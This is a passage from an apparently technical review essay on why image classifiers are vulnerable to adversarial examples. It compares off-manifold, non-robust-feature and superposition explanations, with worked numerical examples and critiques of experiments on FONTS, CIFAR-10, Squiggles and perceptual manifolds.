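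So adversarial examples can exist on the manifold, and a classifier can have them even if no direction lacks data. Photographs may behave differently. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, a codimension of 1, whereas an image manifold might have 20 dimensions out of 3,072. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the ReLU network in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, and that adversarial examples also occur when a classifier is right everywhere on the manifold. Adversarial examples can arise both on and off the manifold, but we can't learn from the spheres how much each mechanism contributes to errors on photographs.

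### From flat data to photographs

The spheres also show why the two-layer theorem doesn't extend easily to curved data. Its proof relies on directions in which the training points have no component. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points span the whole plane, and points on a sphere in 500 dimensions span all 500. Every weight then receives updates, even though each point still has a direction perpendicular to the surface. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a small perpendicular perturbation must exist for a curved manifold.

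Photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace either. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions capture 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and 216 capture 95%. The other 2,856 directions share the last 5%, so training does act on them. This is closer to the setting of Haldar and colleagues, whose proofs cover only linear models. Convolutional networks add another complication because they apply the same weights at every position in an image. A weight that falls on an unchanging background pixel at one position also falls on varied pixels elsewhere, so training changes it.

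Weight decay should remove the leftover weights, but the amount typically used to train image classifiers may be far too small. The fragility of classifiers trained with it is therefore weaker evidence against the leftover-weights account than it seems. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier for about 12,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001, which shrinks an untouched weight by about 1%. The gradient bound that Melamed and colleagues aim for would require a fortyfold reduction, or roughly 3.7 million steps with the same settings.

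Huang's more recent *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the framework to curved manifolds and general ways of measuring a change. He defines the "escape energy" of a point on the manifold as the size of the smallest allowed change that takes it to the decision boundary, and studies how the share of vulnerable points grows with the maximum size of the change. He separates whether such a change exists from whether a particular attack can find it, a distinction directly relevant to the PGD results of Haldar and colleagues. But he takes the classifier as given, so he doesn't settle whether training will put the boundary close to the data.

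Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, look for the cause inside the network instead of in the input space. They trained each layer separately, controlling the ratio of between-class to within-class distances. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more slowly under attack than in a network trained in the usual way. If the effect is real, the number of empty input directions can't be the whole explanation, because both networks were trained on the same data. However, they tested only random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method, which are easy to withstand, and their mathematical analysis covers one hidden layer.

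Transfer is the hardest fact to explain with leftover weights, because those weights differ from one random start to the next. In the 3,000-axis example, the shift of 0.18 that fools one copy of the classifier changes a retrained copy's score by only about 0.02, no more than random noise does. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model too, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will explain it. Low-variance directions that carry signal offer a more definite explanation, and they are the starting point for models in which the brittle patterns are themselves predictive.

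## Theory: how predictive patterns can be easy to reverse

A pattern can be too faint to see in any one pixel and still predict the label almost perfectly when a classifier adds up thousands of pixels. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with an equally faint change to each pixel. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a model of this that is simple enough to work through by hand. Ilyas and colleagues loosely based their framework of non-robust features on that model.

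### Thousands of faint clues

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, matches the label with probability p. The other d features are weak. Each has a mean of only η times the label, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

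Let p be 95%, d be 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and η be 3/√d, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 52% of the time. But the average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or about 0.018. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. That is higher than the strong feature's 95%, so standard training relies on the weak features.

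Now an attacker shifts every weak feature against the label by 2η, or 0.108, which is about a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. The average moves from 0.054 on the correct side of zero to 0.054 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. If the direction of each shift were chosen independently at random instead, the average would typically move by 0.002 and accuracy would stay at 99.86%. A shift of the same size lowers the strong feature only from 1 to 0.89.

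The noise in this model spreads the data in every direction, so no direction lacks data. The attacked weak features have exactly the distribution of the other class. For a typical attacked input, they favour the wrong label by odds of about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right one by 19 to one. Stutz and colleagues require the original label to remain the most probable one, so this input is not an adversarial example by their definition. The classifier's answer counts as a mistake only because we have decided that a shift of 0.108 can't change the input's true class.

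### Why accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other classifier does much better. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p at 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. An attacked positive input with a correct strong feature looks just like a clean negative input whose strong feature is wrong. These misleading clean inputs make up 5% of their class. To reach 99% accuracy overall, the classifier has to label at least four in five of them negative, and it then labels the attacked positives negative at the same rate.

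They also prove that the training method determines whether a classifier favors clean accuracy or robustness. With slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d) and p at most 97.5%, a standard support vector machine scores above 99% on clean data and below 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives a classifier with accuracy p on both clean and attacked data, for any attack budget below 1.

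More data doesn't remove the conflict, since even the best possible classifier for this distribution is fragile. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full data sets. This fits poorly with Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples come from overfitting, since the conflict should then fade as data accumulate.

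However, non-robust features lead to the trade-off only if the robust features can't give perfect accuracy on their own. Setting p below 100% builds this assumption into the model. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional distribution in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a non-robust one because the non-robust feature also helps reduce the loss. The lower clean accuracy of robust models on CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with the theory, but a robust classifier with perfect accuracy would not refute it.

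Any classifier trained on this distribution gives the weak features weights of the same sign. Shifting these features against the label therefore fools all such classifiers, including those trained on separate samples. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, which leftover random weights could not explain.

The arithmetic of combining thousands of weak features depends on their noise being independent. If the noise in every pair of features had a correlation of 0.01, averaging them would give the right answer only 70% of the time. Neighbouring pixels are far more correlated than that, so the weak features can't be single pixels.

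Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for better candidates in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. He broke the pictures down into their singular vectors, which are patterns uncorrelated with each other. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than broad ones, and he found no single pattern that was both highly useful and fragile. But when he added up all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, giving each the sign of its correlation with the label, he got a feature that was highly useful and fragile.

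Goh also gives a formula for linear features. If f(x) is a weighted sum aᵀx, scaled to have variance one, then its correlation with the label under the worst attack is

$$\mathbb E[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

Here ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx, and ‖a‖_* depends on the attacker's norm. For an L∞ budget, ‖a‖_* is the sum of the absolute weights. In the Tsipras model, an attack with a budget of 0.108 reduces the weak features' average from a correlation of 0.95 with the label to −0.95, and the strong feature from 0.90 to 0.79. Adding up many weak features makes the sum more useful but also increases the penalty term.

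### Two ways to measure a distance

Ilyas and colleagues generalise the model to two normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. Maximum-likelihood training learns μ and Σ, and the classifier predicts the label from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, the classifier measures differences relative to how much the data vary in each direction, which is known as the Mahalanobis distance. An L2 attacker's budget is the same in every direction. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a step that is small in L2 distance is large in Mahalanobis distance.

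Suppose the data has two independent coordinates, one broad and one fine. The broad coordinate has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. The fine coordinate has class means of ±0.1, but its standard deviation is only 0.05, so it separates the classes better. The standard classifier gives the fine coordinate 40 times the weight of the broad one and is right 98.7% of the time. Each class mean is about 1 from the origin but only 0.125 from the decision boundary.

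The main theorem says what robust training does to this classifier. The learned means stay correct, and the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. Take 1/λ = 0.1, which here corresponds to changes with a typical length of about 0.31. The learned variance of the broad coordinate rises only from 1 to 1.19, but that of the fine coordinate rises from 0.0025 to 0.117, a 47-fold increase. The robust classifier treats the fine coordinate as if it were much noisier than it is, and gives it about the same weight as the broad one.

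| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on fine coordinate ÷ weight on broad one | 40 | 1.02 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 86.4% |
| Distance from class mean to boundary | 0.125 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.31 | 0.06% | 75% |

Robust training reduces the angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class means from 83 degrees to 40. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the worst such angle over all possible means is smaller for the robust classifier. This is a reduction in what Tanay and Griffin call tilt, but here the tilt is the best response to the data rather than a result of overfitting.

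Another theorem measures the mismatch directly. If an attacker pays a price for the length of each change, set by a constant C, the extra loss of the standard model is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d .$$

For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the two measures of distance agree. With C = 20, it is 0.22 when both variances are 1 and 3.05 when they are 1.9 and 0.1. But μ doesn't appear in the formula, and the loss measures how improbable the attacker can make an input look under its own class, not how often the label flips. The worked example above is closer to what people mean by an adversarial example.

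This only appears to contradict Haldar and colleagues, who argue that classifiers are fragile because they give quiet directions too little weight. Extra weight on a quiet direction can help or hurt, depending on how far apart the classes are along it compared with the attacker's budget. In the birds-and-insects example, the hardest cases were a full unit apart on the beak axis, so extra weight there moved the boundary away from both. In the Gaussian example, the classes are only 0.2 apart on the fine coordinate, so an attacker with a budget of 0.31 can cross the gap.

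### What counts as a non-robust feature?

These models specify their weak features in advance. For real images, researchers need a definition that identifies non-robust features, and the one Ilyas and colleagues proposed drew criticism within months. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls the definition "vacuous", arguing that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data.

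A robust feature can be given a non-robust twin that has the same value wherever the data can fall and the reverse value at nearby points that have zero probability. The twin is exactly as useful, but an attacker can flip it with a tiny step. Every data set therefore has non-robust features by this definition, so we learn nothing about a data set by finding that it has them. The classifier with 3,000 unused inputs is a less artificial example. Its score equals x₁ on all the data, so it is a useful feature, but random leftover weights make it non-robust.

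The objection is much weaker if we restrict the functions allowed. Two different linear functions can agree on all the data only if there is some direction in which the data don't vary. In the Tsipras model, noise makes the data vary in every direction, so no two different linear functions agree on all the data. Nakkiran concludes that the definition depends strongly on which family of classifiers we consider. For deep networks, the relevant family is the functions that training is likely to find, and nobody knows how to describe it.

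Goh found a different gap by mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. Suppose x₁ always equals the label, and z is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mixture

$$f=\frac{x_1+100z}{\sqrt2}$$

has a correlation of 0.71 with the label. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.02 lowers this to −0.72. So f meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though everything useful in it comes from x₁ and nearly everything fragile from z.

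The original team answered both critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Their definition allows Goh's mixtures, but they explain why such mixtures can't account for their experiments, in which they trained new networks on attacked images relabelled with the attacker's target class. If attacks reversed only the useless part of a mixture, the robust part would still indicate the original class. The new networks would then learn to associate robust features with the wrong labels and fail on ordinary images. In the experiments, they did much better than chance on those images.

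Engstrom and colleagues reply to Nakkiran that as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features, fixing the faults of individual models won't solve the problem. This reasonably defends the paper's thesis but not its definition of a non-robust feature, and they leave a better definition to future work. In practice, the experiment has come to define the term, so a non-robust feature is whatever a new network can learn from adversarial perturbations and then use on clean images.

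Robust and non-robust features may not be as separate as the theory assumes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. As evidence, it reports that a classifier trained on data where only non-robust features are useful scores well above chance on a test set where only robust features are useful. If the paper is right, the Tsipras model separates x₁ from the weak features too sharply, and a brittle feature may often be a fragile way of detecting a pattern that people can see.

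### Superposition

A rival account attributes the fragility to how a network stores its features. It builds on the idea from interpretability research that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Their directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates or suppresses others. This *interference* does little harm on normal inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

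For a feature j with direction vⱼ and activation aⱼ, the network reads off

$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where h is the layer's activity and all directions have length one. The sum is the interference.

Suppose a network has to store evidence for four classes in two dimensions. Cat evidence points right, dog up, truck left and ship down. The network's score for "cat" is the cat evidence minus the truck evidence, and its score for "dog" is the dog evidence minus the ship evidence. An input with 1.0 of cat, 0.7 of dog, and 0.1 each of truck and ship scores 0.9 for cat and 0.6 for dog. An attacker changes each amount by 0.08, to 0.92 of cat, 0.78 of dog, 0.18 of truck and 0.02 of ship. The scores become 0.74 for cat and 0.76 for dog, so the network classifies the input as "dog", although it still contains clearly more cat than dog evidence.

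With four dimensions, the scores would equal the evidence. The answer would flip only if each amount changed by 0.15, and the input would then actually contain as much dog as cat. All four features are semantic and none is brittle. The attack succeeds because adding a trace of truck lowers the score for cat. The same mechanism could explain why perturbations look like noise, since they may combine traces of many unrelated features.

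If M features spread evenly over n dimensions, an L2 attacker can move a linear readout √(M/n) times as far as it could without interference. This factor is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. It is about 1.4 for ResNet-18, a common image classifier that reads ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. Such factors are too small to explain attacks like the one on the panda, unless there are far more features than classes or errors build up from layer to layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that errors do build up.

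### Evidence from toy models and real networks

Gorton and Lewis used a toy network, adapted from work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. When each feature is zero most of the time, the network stores more features, even though they interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature was active from 100% down to 10% of the time, and attacked each network with changes 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension. When they calculated the attacks from the network's weights, the correlation was about 0.99. The trend had one clear dip, where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

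Changing how often features are active also changes the data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs give an attacker fewer options. To test the reverse direction, they held the data fixed and used adversarial training, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition. The average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network they examined as in the robust one. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain robustness.

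Nobody can count the true features in a real network. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 that had gone through adversarial training with different L2 budgets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a long list of candidate features, with only a few active at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust ResNets, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

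They also counted how many of these candidate features were active. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. In the first layer, PGD raised it only from 36 to 40. The growth with depth fits the idea that interference builds up. However, an autoencoder fitted to normal activity may need more features to describe any unusual activity, even if interference didn't cause it. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the gap between clean and attacked images.

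A more basic problem is that the theory of brittle features also predicts the main ResNet result. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, it has fewer to store. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes this explanation and tests it in the same toy network. He multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them faint. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. A standard network kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

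The match is impressive, but the set-up almost guaranteed it. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or about 1 with these feature strengths. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so the budget was several times what the attacker needed to create or erase one. The toy network also reconstructs its input and has no labels, so "non-robust" here just means weak, as Elimadi partly acknowledges. The experiment is still useful because it shows that lower superposition can be a by-product of dropping weak features. Evidence that robust networks have less superposition therefore doesn't show that superposition made standard networks fragile.

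Nor do robust networks always have less. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the share pᵢ of a sparse autoencoder's total activity that belongs to each feature, and defined the effective number of features as

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give an effective number of features, F, of 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value in toy models. Across several architectures, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased F while improving robustness when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, but it reduced F on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

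Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The finding rules out the simple version, in which a network has to store fewer features to become robust. But F counts the features in use and doesn't measure how much they interfere with each other, so a network might store more features in a less harmful arrangement. The dip that Gorton and Lewis found for opposite pairs suggests that arrangement matters.

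### Telling interference from brittle features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim more modestly that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Their toy task resembles the example with cats and trucks. Each input contains evidence for k classes, the class with the most evidence is the right answer, and the network has to pass all the evidence through fewer than k dimensions. Because the rule is known, they could check that an attack had left the true class unchanged.

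They calculated the best L2 attack from the geometry of the stored features and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is only limited evidence that the geometry explains the network's fragility. Because the network is linear, the calculated direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients. The two would match just as well in a linear network that was fragile for another reason.

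As the arrangement of features in different networks became more similar, the success rate of attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the similarity to correlations in the data, which influence where training places each feature. Both accounts can therefore explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on the same data, but they lead to different predictions about which networks should resist. If attacks exploit interference, an attack made for a network with too few dimensions to store its features separately should fail against a network with enough. In the four-class example, the change of 0.08 has no effect on the four-dimensional network. If attacks exploit brittle features, extra dimensions should make no difference, because the Tsipras attack fools any accurate classifier however it stores its inputs.

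The decisive experiment would therefore vary superposition in a real image classifier while keeping the data, the features it uses and its clean accuracy the same. Interference would be the better explanation if reducing superposition made the network less vulnerable, whereas brittle features would be the better explanation if vulnerability fell only when the network stopped using certain predictive patterns. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues come closest to this experiment, using image classifiers that have a narrow layer of adjustable width just before the output. They found that attacks on these networks have the structure their theory predicts, but the narrow layer controls superposition only at the last step, and the earlier layers can still store as many overlapping features as before.

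## Measurements of how far adversarial inputs lie from the data

Nobody knows where the data manifold of photographs is, so researchers cannot directly measure how far an adversarial photograph lies from it. They can instead generate images from a formula, which defines the manifold exactly, or estimate the manifold from a sample of real images. Different estimates have led to opposite conclusions about whether attacks are stronger on or off the manifold.

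### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a data set called FONTS by applying random transformations to the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, producing images of 28 × 28 pixels. Six numbers describe each transformation: two for shift, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. The possible images of each letter in a given typeface therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The decoder, the program that draws an image from these numbers, is differentiable, so an algorithm can compute how each pixel changes with each number.

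They attacked small convolutional networks with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image x̃, they then searched for the closest point on the manifold:

$$\pi(\tilde x)=\mathrm{dec}(\tilde z),\qquad \tilde z=\arg\min_{z}\;\|\mathrm{dec}(z)-\tilde x\|_2 .$$

The search adjusted the six transformation numbers z over 100 gradient steps and kept the letter and typeface fixed. In almost every case, the closest point on the manifold was the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image with a flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours.

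A random perturbation would have given nearly the same result. In 784 dimensions, the projection of a random vector onto a given six-dimensional subspace typically has about 9% of the vector's length, since √(6/784) ≈ 0.087, and the perpendicular component has 99.6%. With the 50-dimensional subspaces for EMNIST, the perpendicular component would still have about 97%. The measurement supports the claim that regular adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but it doesn't show that attacks move off the manifold more than random perturbations do.

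Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect right angles. If the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, its gradient there must be exactly perpendicular to the manifold. This predicts an on-manifold part well below 9%, which would be a much stronger finding than near-orthogonality. The ratios Shamir and colleagues measured on photographs were close to those of random directions, so the effect is probably weak there. The assumption of constant loss also can't hold exactly, because Stutz and colleagues found misclassified images along the manifold itself.

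### Attacks that stay on the manifold

To find these images, they ran the attack on the transformation numbers instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta ,$$

with η set to 0.3. Whatever the attack produces is an image that the decoder can draw, so on FONTS the results are just letters in a slightly different position or shape. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (a set of photographs of faces), they trained generative models to act as the decoder. A generative model learns to produce new images that resemble its training data, in this case from a short code.

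They trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a model trained on 8s would draw only 8s. When they tried one model for all classes, some attacks changed the image into another class, so the network's new answer was correct. On-manifold adversarial examples existed in all four data sets, but they were much harder to find than regular ones and usually changed the pixels more.

The main experiment varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images, training five networks at each size. More data reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. These two measures were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic. The success rate of regular attacks hardly changed. For fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% regardless of the test error.

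Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially ordinary generalisation. They are right in the sense that an on-manifold adversarial example is an error on an image that the data distribution could produce. However, Gilmer and colleagues showed with their spheres dataset that on-manifold attacks can succeed even when test error is low.

Regular attacks succeed regardless of test error, which is good evidence that more data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem, at least up to 40,000 images. This result doesn't favour either of the main explanations, because leftover weights and brittle predictive patterns would both persist with more data from the same manifold.

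Stutz and colleagues also found that training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved test accuracy on FONTS, especially with few training images, but the benefit shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate. Regular adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of standard training, which they attribute to the extra noise patterns that the network has to learn.

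### A manifold of 500 dimensions

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that on-manifold attacks are stronger than off-manifold ones. Much of its apparent disagreement with Stutz and colleagues comes from how each team approximated the manifold and limited the attack.

Their first method also uses generative models and attacks the code. The table gives accuracy under this attack and under regular PGD.

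| Data set | Network | Accuracy under regular PGD | Accuracy under attack on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Robust | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against standard networks, the on-manifold attack was stronger than regular PGD only on CIFAR-10. It was far stronger against all three robust networks, but the attacks had different limits. Regular PGD could change each pixel only slightly, whereas the on-manifold attack had a limit on changes to the code but none on changes to the pixels. Xiao and colleagues chose the limit on the code based on the quality of the generated images. The table therefore shows that training against small pixel changes gives little protection against larger, more meaningful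 ones, but not that on-manifold directions are more dangerous for a change of a given size.

A CIFAR-10 network trained on the on-manifold attacks had the opposite weakness, reaching 26.66% accuracy under the on-manifold attack but only 3.21% under regular PGD. Its clean accuracy also fell from 91.80% to 78.93%, although on ImageNet the same method raised it from 74.72% to 78.10%. The improvement in generalisation that Stutz and colleagues found is therefore not reliable.

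Xiao and colleagues use the Gaussian model from Ilyas and colleagues to explain the mismatch. In that model, regular adversarial training mainly increases the variance that the classifier assigns to directions in which the data vary little, while on-manifold training increases it in the directions in which the data vary most. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns in the variances of attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

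The second method controls the size of the change. Xiao and colleagues computed the principal directions of the training images in each class, then confined an L2 attack either to the directions with the most variance, which they treat as the manifold, or to those with the least. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.14%. Attacks reduced this to 12% within the 500 highest-variance directions and to 22% within the 500 lowest-variance directions. The unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%.

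This comparison is fairer than the others because both attacks had the same number of dimensions. It suggests that the network is somewhat more sensitive to directions in which photographs vary a lot. But 500 directions are far more than a manifold of 10 or 20 dimensions spans. If a 20-dimensional manifold lies within those 500 directions, a typical step among them still has 96% of its squared length off the manifold, so Stutz and colleagues would call most such attacks off-manifold. Attacks restricted to the bottom 500 directions, in which photographs barely vary, also caused errors on most images.

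### Curves that cross

Any result about photographs could be due to a poor approximation of the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem with a data set called Squiggles. Each 60 × 60 image shows a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a code and computes the label from the curve's coordinates. The program could therefore recompute the label after any change to the code, so they did not have to assume that small changes preserve it.

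Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a common deep network, on 66 million images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. A pixel attack with an L2 length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. An attack on the code reduced it only to 94.8%, even at the most damaging of nine sizes. These sizes ranged from 0.01875 to 4.8, so a badly chosen attack size is unlikely to explain the difference. Larger changes to the code did less harm because they often changed the correct label or made the curve easier to classify.

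The two attacks also caused different kinds of mistake. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image was from the true boundary by finding how much its code had to change before the correct label changed. Of the images the network got wrong without any attack, 53% were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 6% of images overall. The errors caused by attacks on the code were also closer to the boundary than average. But a pixel attack worked on almost any image, including curves with a large, obvious loop.

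In a second experiment, they added random noise to every training image to expand the data into the region that pixel attacks reach. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel and a typical total length of 4.8, which is 32 times that of the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis could explain 92% of the successful attacks.

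The noise, however, both supplies labelled examples in directions that previously had none and makes faint patterns unreliable, which discourages the network from using them. Either effect could make the network more robust, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original weakness came from missing data or brittle features. The task makes brittle features a somewhat less likely explanation, because whether a curve crosses itself depends on its overall shape, so there is less reason to expect faint pixel patterns that predict the label. Kindermans and Staats say that their results don't explicitly contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

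They also caution against expecting the same benefit on photographs, where noise training has worked much less well. With 120 × 120 images, the noise-trained network had 96.50% accuracy against an attack of the original length. Doubling the attack's length, to keep the change per pixel the same, reduced accuracy to 88.52%. Covering the space around the manifold takes more data as the number of dimensions grows.

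### Fifty directions at once

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many independent directions lead to an error within a short distance. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly with each new direction. The perturbations only became noticeable beyond the 50th direction for a standard network, compared with about the 20th for a robust one.

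They also sampled random combinations of these directions and usually found the boundary at a similar distance, which is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, and for the standard network as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a point.

The count also gives a separate argument that the network is vulnerable off the manifold, whatever attack the researchers used. If the data manifold has 20 dimensions near an image, and the network is vulnerable throughout a 50-dimensional set of directions, then at least 30 independent directions in that set must be perpendicular to the manifold. The argument would fail if the manifold had 50 dimensions or more, but Salvatore and colleagues consider their sample of photographs large enough to make the estimate of about 20 reliable.

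### The set of images that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class c as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}.$$

They usually set the threshold p₀ at 0.9. To sample from the set, they start with an image of random noise, change it step by step to increase the probability of class c, and stop once the probability passes the threshold. At each step, they clip values to the range from 0 to 1.

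They estimate the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λⱼ along the samples' principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the variance is in one direction and D if the variance is equal in all D directions. The second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional manifold, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so ratios close to 1 indicate many dimensions.

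For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the figures were about 10 and 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the network's version of "cat" fills so much of image space that every other image is close to it, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. They illustrate the idea with a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid, whose expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

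$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2 ,$$

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. As d rises from 20 to 3,060, the first term falls from about 509 to 2. The second term matters too, however. A tiny ball can have the full 3,072 dimensions and still be far from almost everything, so a high dimension doesn't by itself put a region close to every image.

Treating the estimate as a dimension of the set is also a problem, because a network's probabilities change continuously with the image. If one image is above the threshold, all sufficiently similar images are too, including those that differ in any of the 3,072 values. By the usual definition, every non-empty perceptual manifold, including that of a robust network, therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions. The estimates can only describe how the samples are spread out.

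For standard networks, this spread comes almost entirely from the noise at the start. If N images consist of independent random noise, their participation ratio is about

$$\frac{D}{1+D/N}.$$

For a million images of CIFAR-10 size, this gives 3,063, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues measured. For ImageNet-sized images, it gives about 130,800, and they report over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50. The network has little effect on the estimate because a very small change to noise is enough to make a standard network label it as a cat.

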